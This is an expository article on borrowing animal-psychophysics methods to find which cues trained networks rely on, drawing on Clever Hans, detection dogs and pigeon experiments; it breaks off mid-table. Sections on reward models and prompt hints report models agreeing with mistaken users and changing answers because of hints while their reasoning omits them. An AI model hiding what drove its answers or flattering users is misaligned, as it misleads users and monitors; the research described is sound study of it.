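# Methods from animal psychophysics for finding which features a trained model relies on

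## Why a high score does not show which cue was learned

Animal psychophysics is the branch of experimental psychology that measures how an animal's behaviour depends on the physical properties of what it sees, hears or smells. Because psychologists cannot ask a pigeon why it pecked the left key, they train it to make a choice, change the stimulus in controlled ways and record which changes alter the choice. Artificial neural networks present a similar problem, because a network can give right answers by relying on a property its developers never had in mind. Several researchers have therefore proposed testing networks the way psychologists test animals.

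A trainer can be wrong about which cue an animal has learned. Rats in Nicholas Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford learned to find their way through a complex maze, apparently by small differences in the colour of its walls. This was odd, because the rat retina supports crude colour vision at best. The experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the colour discrimination disappeared. The story is poorly documented. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, rely on a personal communication from Rawlins to one of them in the early 1990s, which an email confirmed in 2019. They give no numbers and cite no published experiment.

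A *cue*, or *feature*, is any property of the input that a learner could use to choose its response. Colour was the *intended cue* in the maze, the one the trainers wanted the rats to use. The smell was a *shortcut*, or *spurious cue*, because it correlated with the right answer in training but did not define it.

### Two cues and four cells

Suppose that red paint marked the correct path and blue paint the wrong one, and that the two paints smelled different. There are then four possible combinations of colour and smell for a wall, and training uses only two of them.

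| | Smells of red paint | Smells of blue paint |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks red** | Training: enter | Empty |
| **Looks blue** | Empty | Training: stay out |

If each colour of wall always has its own paint smell during training, a rat can choose correctly on every trial by following either colour or smell. More training trials do not show which cue it follows, because both lead to the same choice. To find out, the experimenter has to build a wall that looks red but smells of blue paint, or the reverse.

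One such wall is not quite enough. There are sixteen ways to assign "enter" or "stay out" to the four cells, and four of them agree with the training:

| Rule | Looks red, smells blue | Looks blue, smells red |
|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | Enter | Stay out |
| Follow smell | Stay out | Enter |
| Enter only if both are red | Stay out | Stay out |
| Enter if either is red | Enter | Enter |

A rat that chooses a red wall that smells like the blue one may be following colour, or it may accept any wall that either looks or smells like the red one. Only testing it with a blue wall that smells like the red one can distinguish these explanations. A rat that follows colour should avoid that wall, while a rat that accepts either cue should choose it.

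Real training data usually include a few examples in the "empty" cells, where the two cues disagree. If the cues agree on 95 of every 100 examples, a learner that uses only the shortcut will score 95 per cent. A learner that uses the intended cue but makes occasional mistakes could get the same score.

The usual test in machine learning does not show which cue a network has learned. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and report the score on the part they set aside. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but a random split puts the same two cells into both parts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort them by shape, by location or by the number of white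 pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but fell to random guessing once they controlled for location. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the data alone do not determine which rule a network learns.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

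### Training an animal and training a network

A pigeon must learn to peck a key before it can learn which key to peck. In *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons' Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli*, the experimenters lit one of two keys for eight seconds. Food came at once if the bird pecked the lit key, and at the end of the eight seconds if it did not. Once a bird pecked on 80 per cent of trials, it got food only if it pecked.

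In discrimination training, a response to one stimulus brings food and a response to another does not. On each trial in *Symmetry recognition by pigeons*, a symmetrical pattern appeared on one key and an asymmetrical pattern on the other. Pecking the symmetrical pattern brought food, while pecking the asymmetrical one brought a beep, five seconds with the light off and a repeat of the trial. The experimenters kept changing the side on which the symmetrical pattern appeared so that position would not also be a cue.

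In *Optimisation of cognitive performance in rodent operant (touchscreen) testing*, the animals chose between stripes slanting left and stripes slanting right, and training ended after two consecutive sessions with at least 80 per cent correct. A rat that looked only at one corner of the picture might meet that standard as well as a rat that used the slant of the stripes.

A *classifier*, a network that sorts inputs into categories, learns from labelled examples. Its developers measure the error between its output and the correct label, and compute how a small change in each of its weights (the adjustable numbers that turn input into output) would affect that error. They shift all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeat this with further examples, often for millions of steps. Because the error depends only on the output and the label, if two properties of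 the inputs predict the label equally well, using the one the developers care about does not reduce the error any more than using the other.

A *reward model* is a network trained on human preferences to score answers. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The network gives the answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and a common method treats

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

as the probability that a person prefers the first. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the choices people actually made. Length, confidence or flattery will raise the score if they go with preference, whatever the raters thought they were judging.

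A chat assistant starts as a language model, which learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it on sample conversations. The last stage, reinforcement learning, most resembles rewarding the pigeon with food. The model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

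A *misaligned feature* is a property that was rewarded in training and now steers a model away from what its developers wanted. Agreement with the user is an example. If the users in the training conversations were mostly right, the true answer was usually also the agreeable one. As with the rats, a high score then doesn't show which cue the model learned. Only test cases in which the user is wrong can show this, because there the true answer and the agreeable answer differ.

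A worse problem arises if raters prefer agreement even when the user is mistaken. The training data then includes examples where agreeing and being correct differ, but the wrong answer is rewarded in them. A model that learns to agree has learned exactly what was rewarded. Testing the model with mistaken users would expose the habit, but would not show whether it came from such examples or from training that had no examples with mistaken users.

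### Testing without teaching

A *test trial* presents a new stimulus without feedback that could teach the answer. Suppose the experimenter gave food for following colour whenever colour and smell disagreed. A rat that started out following smell could learn to follow colour during the test, and the experimenter would mistakenly attribute that choice to the original training.

One solution is to give no food on test trials, whatever the animal does, but animals may react badly to this. *Digital embryos* describes pigeons that had learned to sort computer-generated shapes into two classes. When test trials brought no feedback, four of the birds refused to peck at all. In *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees (Poecile atricapillus)*, the experimenters first rewarded only 85 per cent of the trials that would normally have earned food, so that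 before testing the birds had already met trials with neither reward nor punishment.

The other solution is to give food after any choice. The pigeon experimenters switched to this method after their birds stopped pecking. It also appears in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, where each test session mixed 24 trials on new tissue images with 144 ordinary training trials. Every choice on a new image brought food, whether or not the experimenters recorded it as correct. A bird might in principle learn that unfamiliar images always bring food and stop looking carefully. Keeping test trials rare, here one in seven, reduces that danger.

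The equivalent step for a network is to freeze its weights. A network learns when training changes its weights, so a frozen network is the same after a million test trials as it was before the first. A tester can therefore do what is impossible with an animal, which is to present an item, change one cue and present it again with no chance that practice caused the difference.

Chat models need more care because they can learn a pattern within a conversation without any change to their weights. In *Position* (2025), Rane, Kirkman and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each choice was correct, and the model learned which word of each pair was right within three to five trials. Each test item should therefore go in a new conversation, with no feedback on earlier answers. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that a model's memory, tool access and operator instructions can all change how it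 appears, so testers have to hold these constant too. Feedback is appropriate when studying learning within the conversation, as in *CheeseBench* (2026), which tests language models on published rodent protocols with a numerical reward as the only feedback.

### What psychophysics adds

Psychophysicists want to know exactly what changed between one stimulus and the next, which a network's failure on a few odd pictures does not show. *High-Yield Methods for Accurate Two-Alternative Visual Psychophysics in Head-Fixed Mice* (Burgess, Lak and colleagues, 2017) describes holding a mouse's head still so that a visual stimulus can be repeated reliably, while the mouse answers by turning a small wheel. Exact repetition is easy with a network, but changing one cue without changing others is as hard as it is with an animal, where a new coat of paint, for example, changes both an object's colour and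 its smell.

They also run many trials. A subject that guesses between two keys will get at least seven out of ten right about 17 per cent of the time, but at least seventy out of a hundred right only about four times in 100,000.

With enough trials the experimenter can measure *stimulus control*, the degree to which behaviour changes when a given cue changes. For a yes-or-no response and a cue that is either present or absent, a simple measure is

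P(response | cue present) − P(response | cue absent),

with every other cue held fixed. A rat that follows only smell scores 1 for smell and 0 for colour. For a rat that enters only if both are red, colour scores 1 when the wall smells of red paint and 0 when it smells of blue. The measurement therefore has to include the setting of the other cues.

When a cue can be varied by degrees, experimenters can plot performance against its strength, and the shape of the curve can also be evidence about other cues. *Classification of human breathing sounds by the common vampire bat, Desmodus rotundus* describes bats choosing among three alternatives while the experimenters varied the loudness of the sounds over 35 decibels in steps of 5. Each point on the curve was based on at least 30 trials, and one curve took 8 to 12 days. At the faintest levels the bats performed at chance. If they had been using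 a smell or some movement by the experimenter, turning down the sound should not have made them perform worse. The Oxford experimenters could have run the same check by fading the colour of the walls.

Individual animals differ enough that an average can mislead. In *An Automated Visual Psychophysics Method to Measure Visual Function in Swine Preclinical Animal Model*, two pigs reliably chose the correct image at contrasts above 60 per cent, while a third pig's choices were never distinguishable from guessing. An animal's readiness to respond can also drift. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* reports that the amount of evidence animals needed before responding, called their decision criterion, shifted with the session's stimuli and the most recent trials. A change in response rate is therefore weak evidence about a cue unless the experimenter has checked for such drift.

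### Proposals to use these methods on AI

Rane and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, take five principles from research on animal cognition:

1. Design control conditions with an adversarial attitude, as if trying to refute one's own explanation.
2. Check that a result survives changes of stimulus.
3. Study the kinds of failure as well as their number.
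4. Keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about the mechanism behind it.
5. Fit the task to the subject, so that an irrelevant demand does not hide an ability.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar case in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a 2025 invited talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*, a 2026 *AI Magazine* article. Her written version of the talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, covers much of the same ground as Rane and colleagues. She also warns that people tend to see human qualities in animals and machines, and she urges researchers to publish negative results.

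In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. A second group, led by Scarf, noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes, so the infants could have been responding to either the helping or the bouncing. When Scarf's group moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, infants preferred the puppet from the scenes with the bounce. Hamlin, the first author of the original study, replied that the new scenes differed in other ways and might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Testing a combination of cues that was missing from the original experiment can therefore lead to a dispute about what else changed.

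In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) worry as much about denying abilities that a system has as about granting ones it lacks. All three sets of authors use Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, to warn against granting too much. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the opposite mistake with dogs. In early experiments, a reward was moved out of sight inside a container, and the dogs failed to find it where it had been left. Researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, which were tracking it instead of the reward.

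These authors mostly ask what a system can do, and the dog experiment was a bad test of that. It did show which cue the dogs followed when the container and the reward were separated. For misaligned features, which cue a system follows matters more than what it can do, because a model that agrees with a mistaken user may still know the right answer.

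## Blind tests and removal of the suspected cue

In 1904, a horse in Berlin named Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping his right forefoot. Fraud by his owner, Mr von Osten, was unlikely, because Hans also answered correctly for other people when von Osten was away. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907) describes the experiments he ran to find out what the horse was responding to.

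### Who knew the answer

Pfungst tested Hans on each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

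For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. They then repeated each sum with both men knowing the total.

Keeping the answer from the questioner was not always enough. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates whose weekdays the questioner did not know, but the stable keeper, who was standing nearby, admitted knowing those four. Hans failed with more remote dates. Modern experimenters therefore prefer a *double-blind* test, in which neither the handler nor anyone else who could influence the animal or the scoring knows the right answer.

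The blind tests showed that Hans needed someone present who knew the answer, but not how the answer reached him.

### What the horse could see

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear his silent inner speech, and he tested this by removing the supposed sound. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten blocked it, for example by putting lined muffs on the horse's ears, and all 28 right when he left a path for it. Pfungst repeated the tests and got some correct answers even with the sound supposedly blocked. Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all, even silently. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's expectations had influenced the results. An experimenter who expects a particular result from a removal test can apparently produce it unintentionally.

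Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The questioner stood to the horse's right, where Hans could hear but not see him, and asked for a number. He then stepped into view and repeated the problem. Hans answered correctly on 89 per cent of the 56 trials on which he could see the questioner, and on 6 per cent of the 35 on which he could not. Another 11 trials were uncertain, because Hans strained so hard to see the questioner that he might have caught a glimpse.

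The trials on which Hans saw past the blinders ruled out discomfort as the cause of his failures. Blinders are uncomfortable, and an upset horse might answer badly for that reason alone. But Hans wore them on all 102 trials and still did well whenever he could see the questioner.

A removal test is only as reliable as the evidence that the cue was removed. An earlier set of blinders was too small and stuck out from the horse's head because von Osten had cut the straps, so it was sometimes unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 24 per cent right when he clearly could not see the questioner and 72 per cent right in the 39 uncertain cases. Von Osten counted the uncertain cases as ones in which the horse could not see, which raised Hans's score for those trials to about 53 per cent and made it seem that he did not need his eyes.

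Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials when Pfungst lowered his head, whether or not he had asked anything. If Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

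Adding one cue can accidentally add another. When people tried to interrupt the tapping by shouting "Halt" or "Wrong", they succeeded in 7 of 21 attempts, which suggested that Hans was also listening. Pfungst suspected that people moved as they shouted. Once he learned to shout while keeping completely still, his shouts had no effect.

Pfungst then took the part of the horse himself. He asked 25 people, one at a time, to stand beside him and think of a number while he tapped with his hand until he saw a signal to stop. They did not know what he was looking for. All but two made the same kind of head movement, which was seldom as large as a millimetre. One of the two exceptions had also tried repeatedly to get a response from Hans and never succeeded. In another 350 trials, 12 people thought of one of four or six ideas, such as "up" or "no", and Pfungst named the right one 73 per cent of the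 time. Honest questioners other than the horse's owner therefore also made the movement without noticing.

### Detection dogs

The handler of a police dog searching for drugs or explosives may have a hunch about where they are. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) reports a test of 18 dog-handler teams in a church that contained no drugs or explosives, so any alert was a mistake. According to UC Davis (2011), the experimenters told the handlers that each of four rooms might hold up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the scent in two of them. One room held only the paper, one held only decoys (sausage and tennis balls) to attract the dog, one held paper at the site of a decoy, and one held neither. Each team searched every room twice.

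The handlers reported 225 alerts. AviationPros, a trade publication, noted that handlers reported no alerts in only 21 of the 144 searches. The average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions, but the locations of the alerts did. Handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else in the marked rooms, and more at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls. Because the handlers had been led to expect scent in every room, the experiment cannot show how many alerts they would have reported if they had thought the church contained no scent.

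It also does not show what the dogs did. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) points out that the handlers called the alerts and nobody separately observed the dogs. A dog may have picked up an unintended signal, as Hans did, or a handler may have mistaken ordinary sniffing near the paper for an alert. Only the first would show that the dog was using the handler as a cue.

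DeChant and colleagues filmed 59 teams searching three rooms, two of which held a scent. They told about half the handlers that one room was empty and told the rest nothing about the rooms. The two groups did not differ in false alerts, but this is weak evidence against an effect of belief. The groups reported equal expectations of finding a scent in the empty room, so the instructions may not have changed what the handlers believed.

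The 2026 study *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability of Explosive Detection Dogs* used a stricter procedure. Neither the handler nor the operator knew which box held the target. The operator watched by video, and the handler faced away from the dog until a light showed whether the dog's choice was correct.

### Dogs that smell cancer

Blinding the handler does not rule out cues in the samples themselves. *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection dogs* (Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues, 2014) describes training ten dogs to pick out urine from men with prostate cancer. Only two learned the full task, which was to pick one cancer patient's sample from among samples from men without cancer. The trainer did not know which sample was which, and learned from an out-of-sight investigator whether the dog was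 right.

Dog A, a Labrador, chose correctly in 80 per cent of its last 30 training runs. It had also picked the cancer sample in six of eight runs with unfamiliar samples, and the team was convinced that it could smell cancer. The experimenters then gave it a double-blind test with four samples at a time, all from men whose urine it had never smelled. It found 2 of 15 cancers, when guessing would have found about 4. Dog B, a Border Collie, was right in half of its last 30 training runs, but found 4 of 16 cancers in its own test, the number expected from guessing.

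The handlers were blind in training as well as in testing, so unintended signals from them do not explain the drop. Elliker and colleagues think the dogs had memorised the smell of individual donors. Samples were scarce, and the cancer samples in dog A's last 30 training runs came from only 12 men.

They also considered whether dog A had failed the first test because the handler rewarded every choice with food, which might have led the dog to give up a method that had been working. After eight more months of training, the dog took a second test, in which a referee on the telephone told the handler at once whether each choice was right, so that only correct choices earned food. Although this feedback could in principle have taught the dog during the test, dog A found only 2 of 16.

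Prostate cancer may still have a smell. In a later double-blind pilot, *Feasibility of integrating canine olfaction with chemical and microbial profiling of urine*, two extensively trained dogs each detected 5 of 7 cancers. One dog correctly passed over 70 per cent of the samples from men without cancer, and the other 76 per cent.

### Necessary cues and sufficient cues

Removing a cue tests whether a response depends on it. This can give a different result from inserting the cue where it was absent, which tests whether the cue is enough to change the response.

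Suppose some photographs of horses carry a printed copyright tag, and a classifier might be using the tag. An experimenter could erase the tag from a picture of a horse or paste it onto a picture of a car.

| The classifier answers "horse" if it detects | Erase the tag from a horse picture | Paste the tag on to a car picture |
|---|---|---|
| The tag | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| The animal | No change | No change |
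| Both together | Answer changes | No change |
| Either one | No change | Answer changes |

An experimenter needs to both erase and paste tags, because erasing alone would miss a classifier that accepts either cue, and pasting alone would miss one that needs both.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. The researchers tested an older type of classifier, which summarises small patches of the image and is not a neural network. It no longer recognised a horse when they edited out the tag, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they added the tag. A neural network tested for comparison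 gave virtually the same output with and without the tag.

The standard scores did not reflect this difference. On horses, the older classifier's average precision (a measure of how well it ranks horse pictures above the rest) was 80.5 per cent, and the neural network's was 81.6 per cent.

The tag cannot have been the older classifier's only cue, since four in five horse pictures had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used the hurdles at riding competitions. Across the whole collection, it was therefore closer to the "either one" row, and erasing the tag from a picture with a hurdle might not have changed its output.

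Removal also makes a stimulus strange. Erasing a tag leaves a retouched patch unlike anything in training, and the patch itself could upset a classifier. The remedy is a *sham removal*, which disturbs the stimulus in the same way but leaves the suspected cue in place. For Hans, this was the blinders on the trials when he could still see. For a photograph, it could be retouching an equally large patch in another corner. The effect of the cue is then

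(change after real removal) − (change after sham removal).

The comparison network partly filled this role. Its answer stayed the same after the edit, which showed that the horse was still recognisable but not whether the older classifier was sensitive to the retouching. Tests that insert the cue also need a sham control, such as different text of the same size in the same corner.

### Planted cues and retraining

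Machine-learning researchers now use "Clever Hans" as a general name for a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes models with this problem as common in medical tasks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found the problem widespread in models that learn from unlabeled data and serve as the basis for many later systems.

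Experimenters can also plant a shortcut in the training data, so they know in advance what a test should find. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) did this with recordings of emotional speech, adding coughs only to the clips labelled "happy". On the usual measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's score for detecting happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, probably because it had learned to detect the coughs.

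*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes a method that removes the suspected cue from the training data. It breaks images into component patterns, ranks the patterns by how far they overlap a planted watermark, removes the highest-ranked ones and retrains the model. It outperformed the comparison methods on all three kinds of watermark. Because retraining produces a different model, an improvement is only indirect evidence about any particular decision by the original, so the method is better suited to fixing a model than to finding which features it relied on.

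### Hints in a prompt

With language models, researchers more often insert a cue than remove one. They ask a multiple-choice question without a hint, ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options, and count how often the answer changes to that option. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, so researchers can also check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

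Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers in worked examples. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

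An answer can change for reasons unrelated to the hint, since models are sensitive to small differences in wording and do not always give the same answer twice. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured this background rate, which serves the same purpose as a sham insertion, at about 1 to 5 per cent. Their hints generally changed 10 to 30 per cent of the reasoning models' answers. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence in 59 per cent of the cases where its answer had switched, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without the special training in reasoning.

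One of the cues is close to the misaligned feature of agreeing with the user. After the model answered, the user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Almost no model that then changed its answer gave the user's doubt as the reason.

Young ran a larger study of 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. On average the hints changed between 20.2 per cent of answers, for MiniMax-M2.5, and 44.6 per cent, for Qwen3.5-27B. Young ran each question without a hint only once, so these figures include some answers that would have changed anyway. Five of the hints were in words, and how often the reasoning acknowledged them varied a good deal:

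| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this option as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

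The models were least open about the two hints that relied on social pressure. Some of the other hints may also have revealed that the question was part of a test.

The percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged, so they should not be read as fixed properties of a model. Young's main judge, another language model, assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint and found acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of all cases. A second procedure, which first searched for keywords, found it in 82.6 per cent. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the main judge found acknowledgement in 53.9 per cent of cases and the second procedure in 97.3 per cent, presumably because a model can mention the professor without stating that the opinion changed its answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit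 hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. Young used a rough keyword count and found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning mentioned hints, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that written reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They had three small models answer the same questions many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for one model but below 50 per cent for the other two. For hints hidden in tags or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.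 The researchers also substituted three dots for reasoning that omitted the hint. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

This is a fair objection to calling every explanation that doesn't mention the hint a fabrication. It is less useful to someone monitoring a model in use, because they usually see one attempt rather than 16. It also doesn't change the main behavioural result. If adding a professor's opinion changes far more answers than a sham hint would, the opinion influences the model, whatever the model writes about it.

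### Cues that nobody suspects

An experimenter can only remove or insert a cue they have thought of. Von Osten tested sound because he suspected it. Mr Schillings, for whom Hans also answered well, tried to distract the horse with various movements but failed because he did not know that only upward ones mattered.

Unlike removing a suspected cue, a blind test doesn't require anyone to guess what the cue is. It removes everything that a person who knows the answer might give away, but it covers only cues that come from people. *Working Dogs*, a journal editorial, describes medical detection dogs whose performance suddenly dropped. Their trainers, Guest and colleagues, traced the problem to how the urine samples were prepared. In early training, the dogs had been helped by a cue that depended on whether someone had put a test strip into the sample. Blinding the handlers could not have exposed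 that cue, and nobody would have thought to remove it before the drop.

Lapuschkin and colleagues did not suspect the copyright tag either. They found it with a heatmap, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. The neural network that did not rely on the tag used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that the developers had added at the edges of photographs to make them square. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. Changing how the strips were made then strongly affected the network's answers. Masking parts of an image at random is another way to look for cues without suspecting a particular one beforehand.

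The hint studies have the same limit. A model that ignored all six of Young's hints might still prefer the longest option, and tests using those hints would not detect that preference.

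## Separating correlated cues in trained animals

An experimenter who builds several cues into the training stimuli knows which cues the animal might rely on and can test each one separately. A *compound stimulus* consists of two or more cues that always appear together in training. An *element test* presents one of those cues without the others. A *cue-conflict test* recombines the cues so that those that agreed in training now call for different responses.

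### Reynolds's two pigeons

The best-known experiment of this kind is George Reynolds's *Attention in the Pigeon* (1961). Vila and Monroy (2015), in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*, describe how he trained two pigeons with a white triangle on a red background and a white circle on a green one. Each stimulus stayed on the pecking key for three minutes at a time. Pecking at the triangle on red brought food at unpredictable intervals averaging three minutes, while pecking at the circle on green never did.

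After six sessions, Reynolds presented the triangle and the circle on black, and the red and the green without any shape. He gave no food during these tests. Giving food at unpredictable intervals in training helps with such tests, because a bird used to waiting for food will keep pecking for a while when none comes.

One bird pecked mostly at the triangle, and the other mostly at the red key. Neither pecked much at the circle or the green key. Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of a stimulus. By "attend" he meant only that the stimulus controlled the bird's response.

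Nothing in the procedure explains why the two birds differed. One cue may have been easier for one bird to pick up than for the other, or earlier learning may have blocked a bird from learning about one of the cues.

In a second experiment, coloured lamps beside the key signalled whether pecking at the shape or the colour would earn food, and the birds' pecking at the colour came to depend on the lamp. An element test may therefore give different results in different settings.

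Reynolds's famous result came from only two birds, one that relied on colour and one that relied on shape. Vila and Monroy point out that later experiments with pigeons did not reproduce it cleanly. In those experiments, colour tended to dominate shape.

### Cues that an animal has learned but does not use

If a bird pecks at red and ignores the triangle, it may have learned nothing about the triangle. Or it may have learned that the triangle goes with food, but not strongly enough to peck at one on an unfamiliar black background.

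Reynolds's test cannot show whether a bird ignored a cue or learned not to peck at it. Vila and Monroy cite this objection from Rodewald (1979), who noted that the bird controlled by colour hardly pecked at either the triangle, which had always been paired with food, or the circle, which never had. Because both rates were near zero, the low rate for the circle could have either explanation.

In Wilkie and Masson's (1976) element test, pigeons pecked almost only at the colour. To find out whether the birds had also learned about shape, the experimenters used a *resistance-to-reinforcement test*, in which they gave food for responses to the separate elements and measured how quickly the birds learned. If the birds had learned nothing about shape in the original training, that training should not have helped them learn to respond to the rewarded shape. The results showed that they had learned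 about both shape and colour. Wilkie and Masson concluded that a lack of pecking was poor evidence that a bird had not attended to a cue.

This test deliberately breaks the rule against teaching during a test, so it has to come last, and repeating it on the same bird may give a different result.

Sutton and Roberts, in *Attentional Processes in Compound Stimulus Processing by Pigeons*, describe a maze in which food was always in the white box and never in the black one, while the boxes swapped sides at random. Rats often began by always turning the same way. Experiments in the 1940s and 1950s suggested that rats responding only to position still learned which colour went with food. Some psychologists had argued that rats learned nothing about black and white during this phase.

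An animal can therefore learn about a cue without using it. If the animal responds in an element test, that is good evidence that the cue is sufficient in that setting, but a lack of response is much weaker evidence that the animal knows nothing about the cue.

### When one cue would be enough

*Multiple Feature Use in Pigeons' Category Discrimination* (Lea, Pothos and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments on whether pigeons use one cue or several. Birds were much more likely to use several cues when they could not be right every time with only one. When a single cue was enough, some birds used only one. There were exceptions in both directions, and birds did not always favour the cue that best predicted food.

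In their own first experiment, the researchers used circles that differed in both colour and size. Either cue alone was enough for a perfect score, but every pigeon used both. The researchers had chosen cues that belonged to the whole circle, so a bird could not miss one by looking at the wrong part. In Reynolds's experiment, a bird might have looked at the red background and paid little attention to the triangle in front of it.

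Their second experiment used striped patches that differed in colour, slant and stripe width. They adjusted the size of the differences until the birds learned about all three cues at roughly the same rate. All three then controlled the birds' choices, and no cue dominated consistently across birds. Unequal salience may therefore explain some of the cases in which only one cue seemed to control choices.

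Vila and Monroy found something similar in people. Four students had to escape from a virtual Mayan temple by finding a hidden spot marked by a right-angled corner and a purple symbol. When the experimenters tested the two cues separately, all four students relied more on the symbol. In a second experiment, which varied the colour of the symbols, participants relied more on the corner.

### One perfect cue and four imperfect ones

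In most real training data, some cues are more reliable than others. In *Focused and distributed*, Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) trained six pigeons to sort rings of five coloured circles into two categories, A and B. Each position in the ring was a cue with two possible colours, one typical of A and one typical of B. At one position, the colour always matched the category. At each of the other four, it matched in three of the four training stimuli from each category.

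Every training stimulus therefore had exactly one misleading circle. A bird could always be right by using the perfect cue, or by ignoring it and following the majority of three or more imperfect cues. If it used only one or two imperfect cues, it could be right at most 75 per cent of the time.

On each trial, a bird first had to peck the stimulus, anywhere on the ring or the black area around it. The required number of pecks eventually rose to six. The bird then pecked one of two buttons to choose a category. A correct choice brought food, and a wrong one brought darkness and a repeat of the trial.

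All six birds reached 90 per cent correct in both categories. They then had 12 test sessions. Each session began with a short warm-up, followed by 36 test trials mixed with 120 training trials. Any choice on a test trial brought food.

| Stimulus | What the bird saw | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Perfect cue, three imperfect cues that agreed with it and one that did not | 93.4% |
| Prototype | All five cues in agreement | 96.1% |
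| One imperfect cue missing | An empty circle in place of an imperfect cue that agreed | 86.3% |
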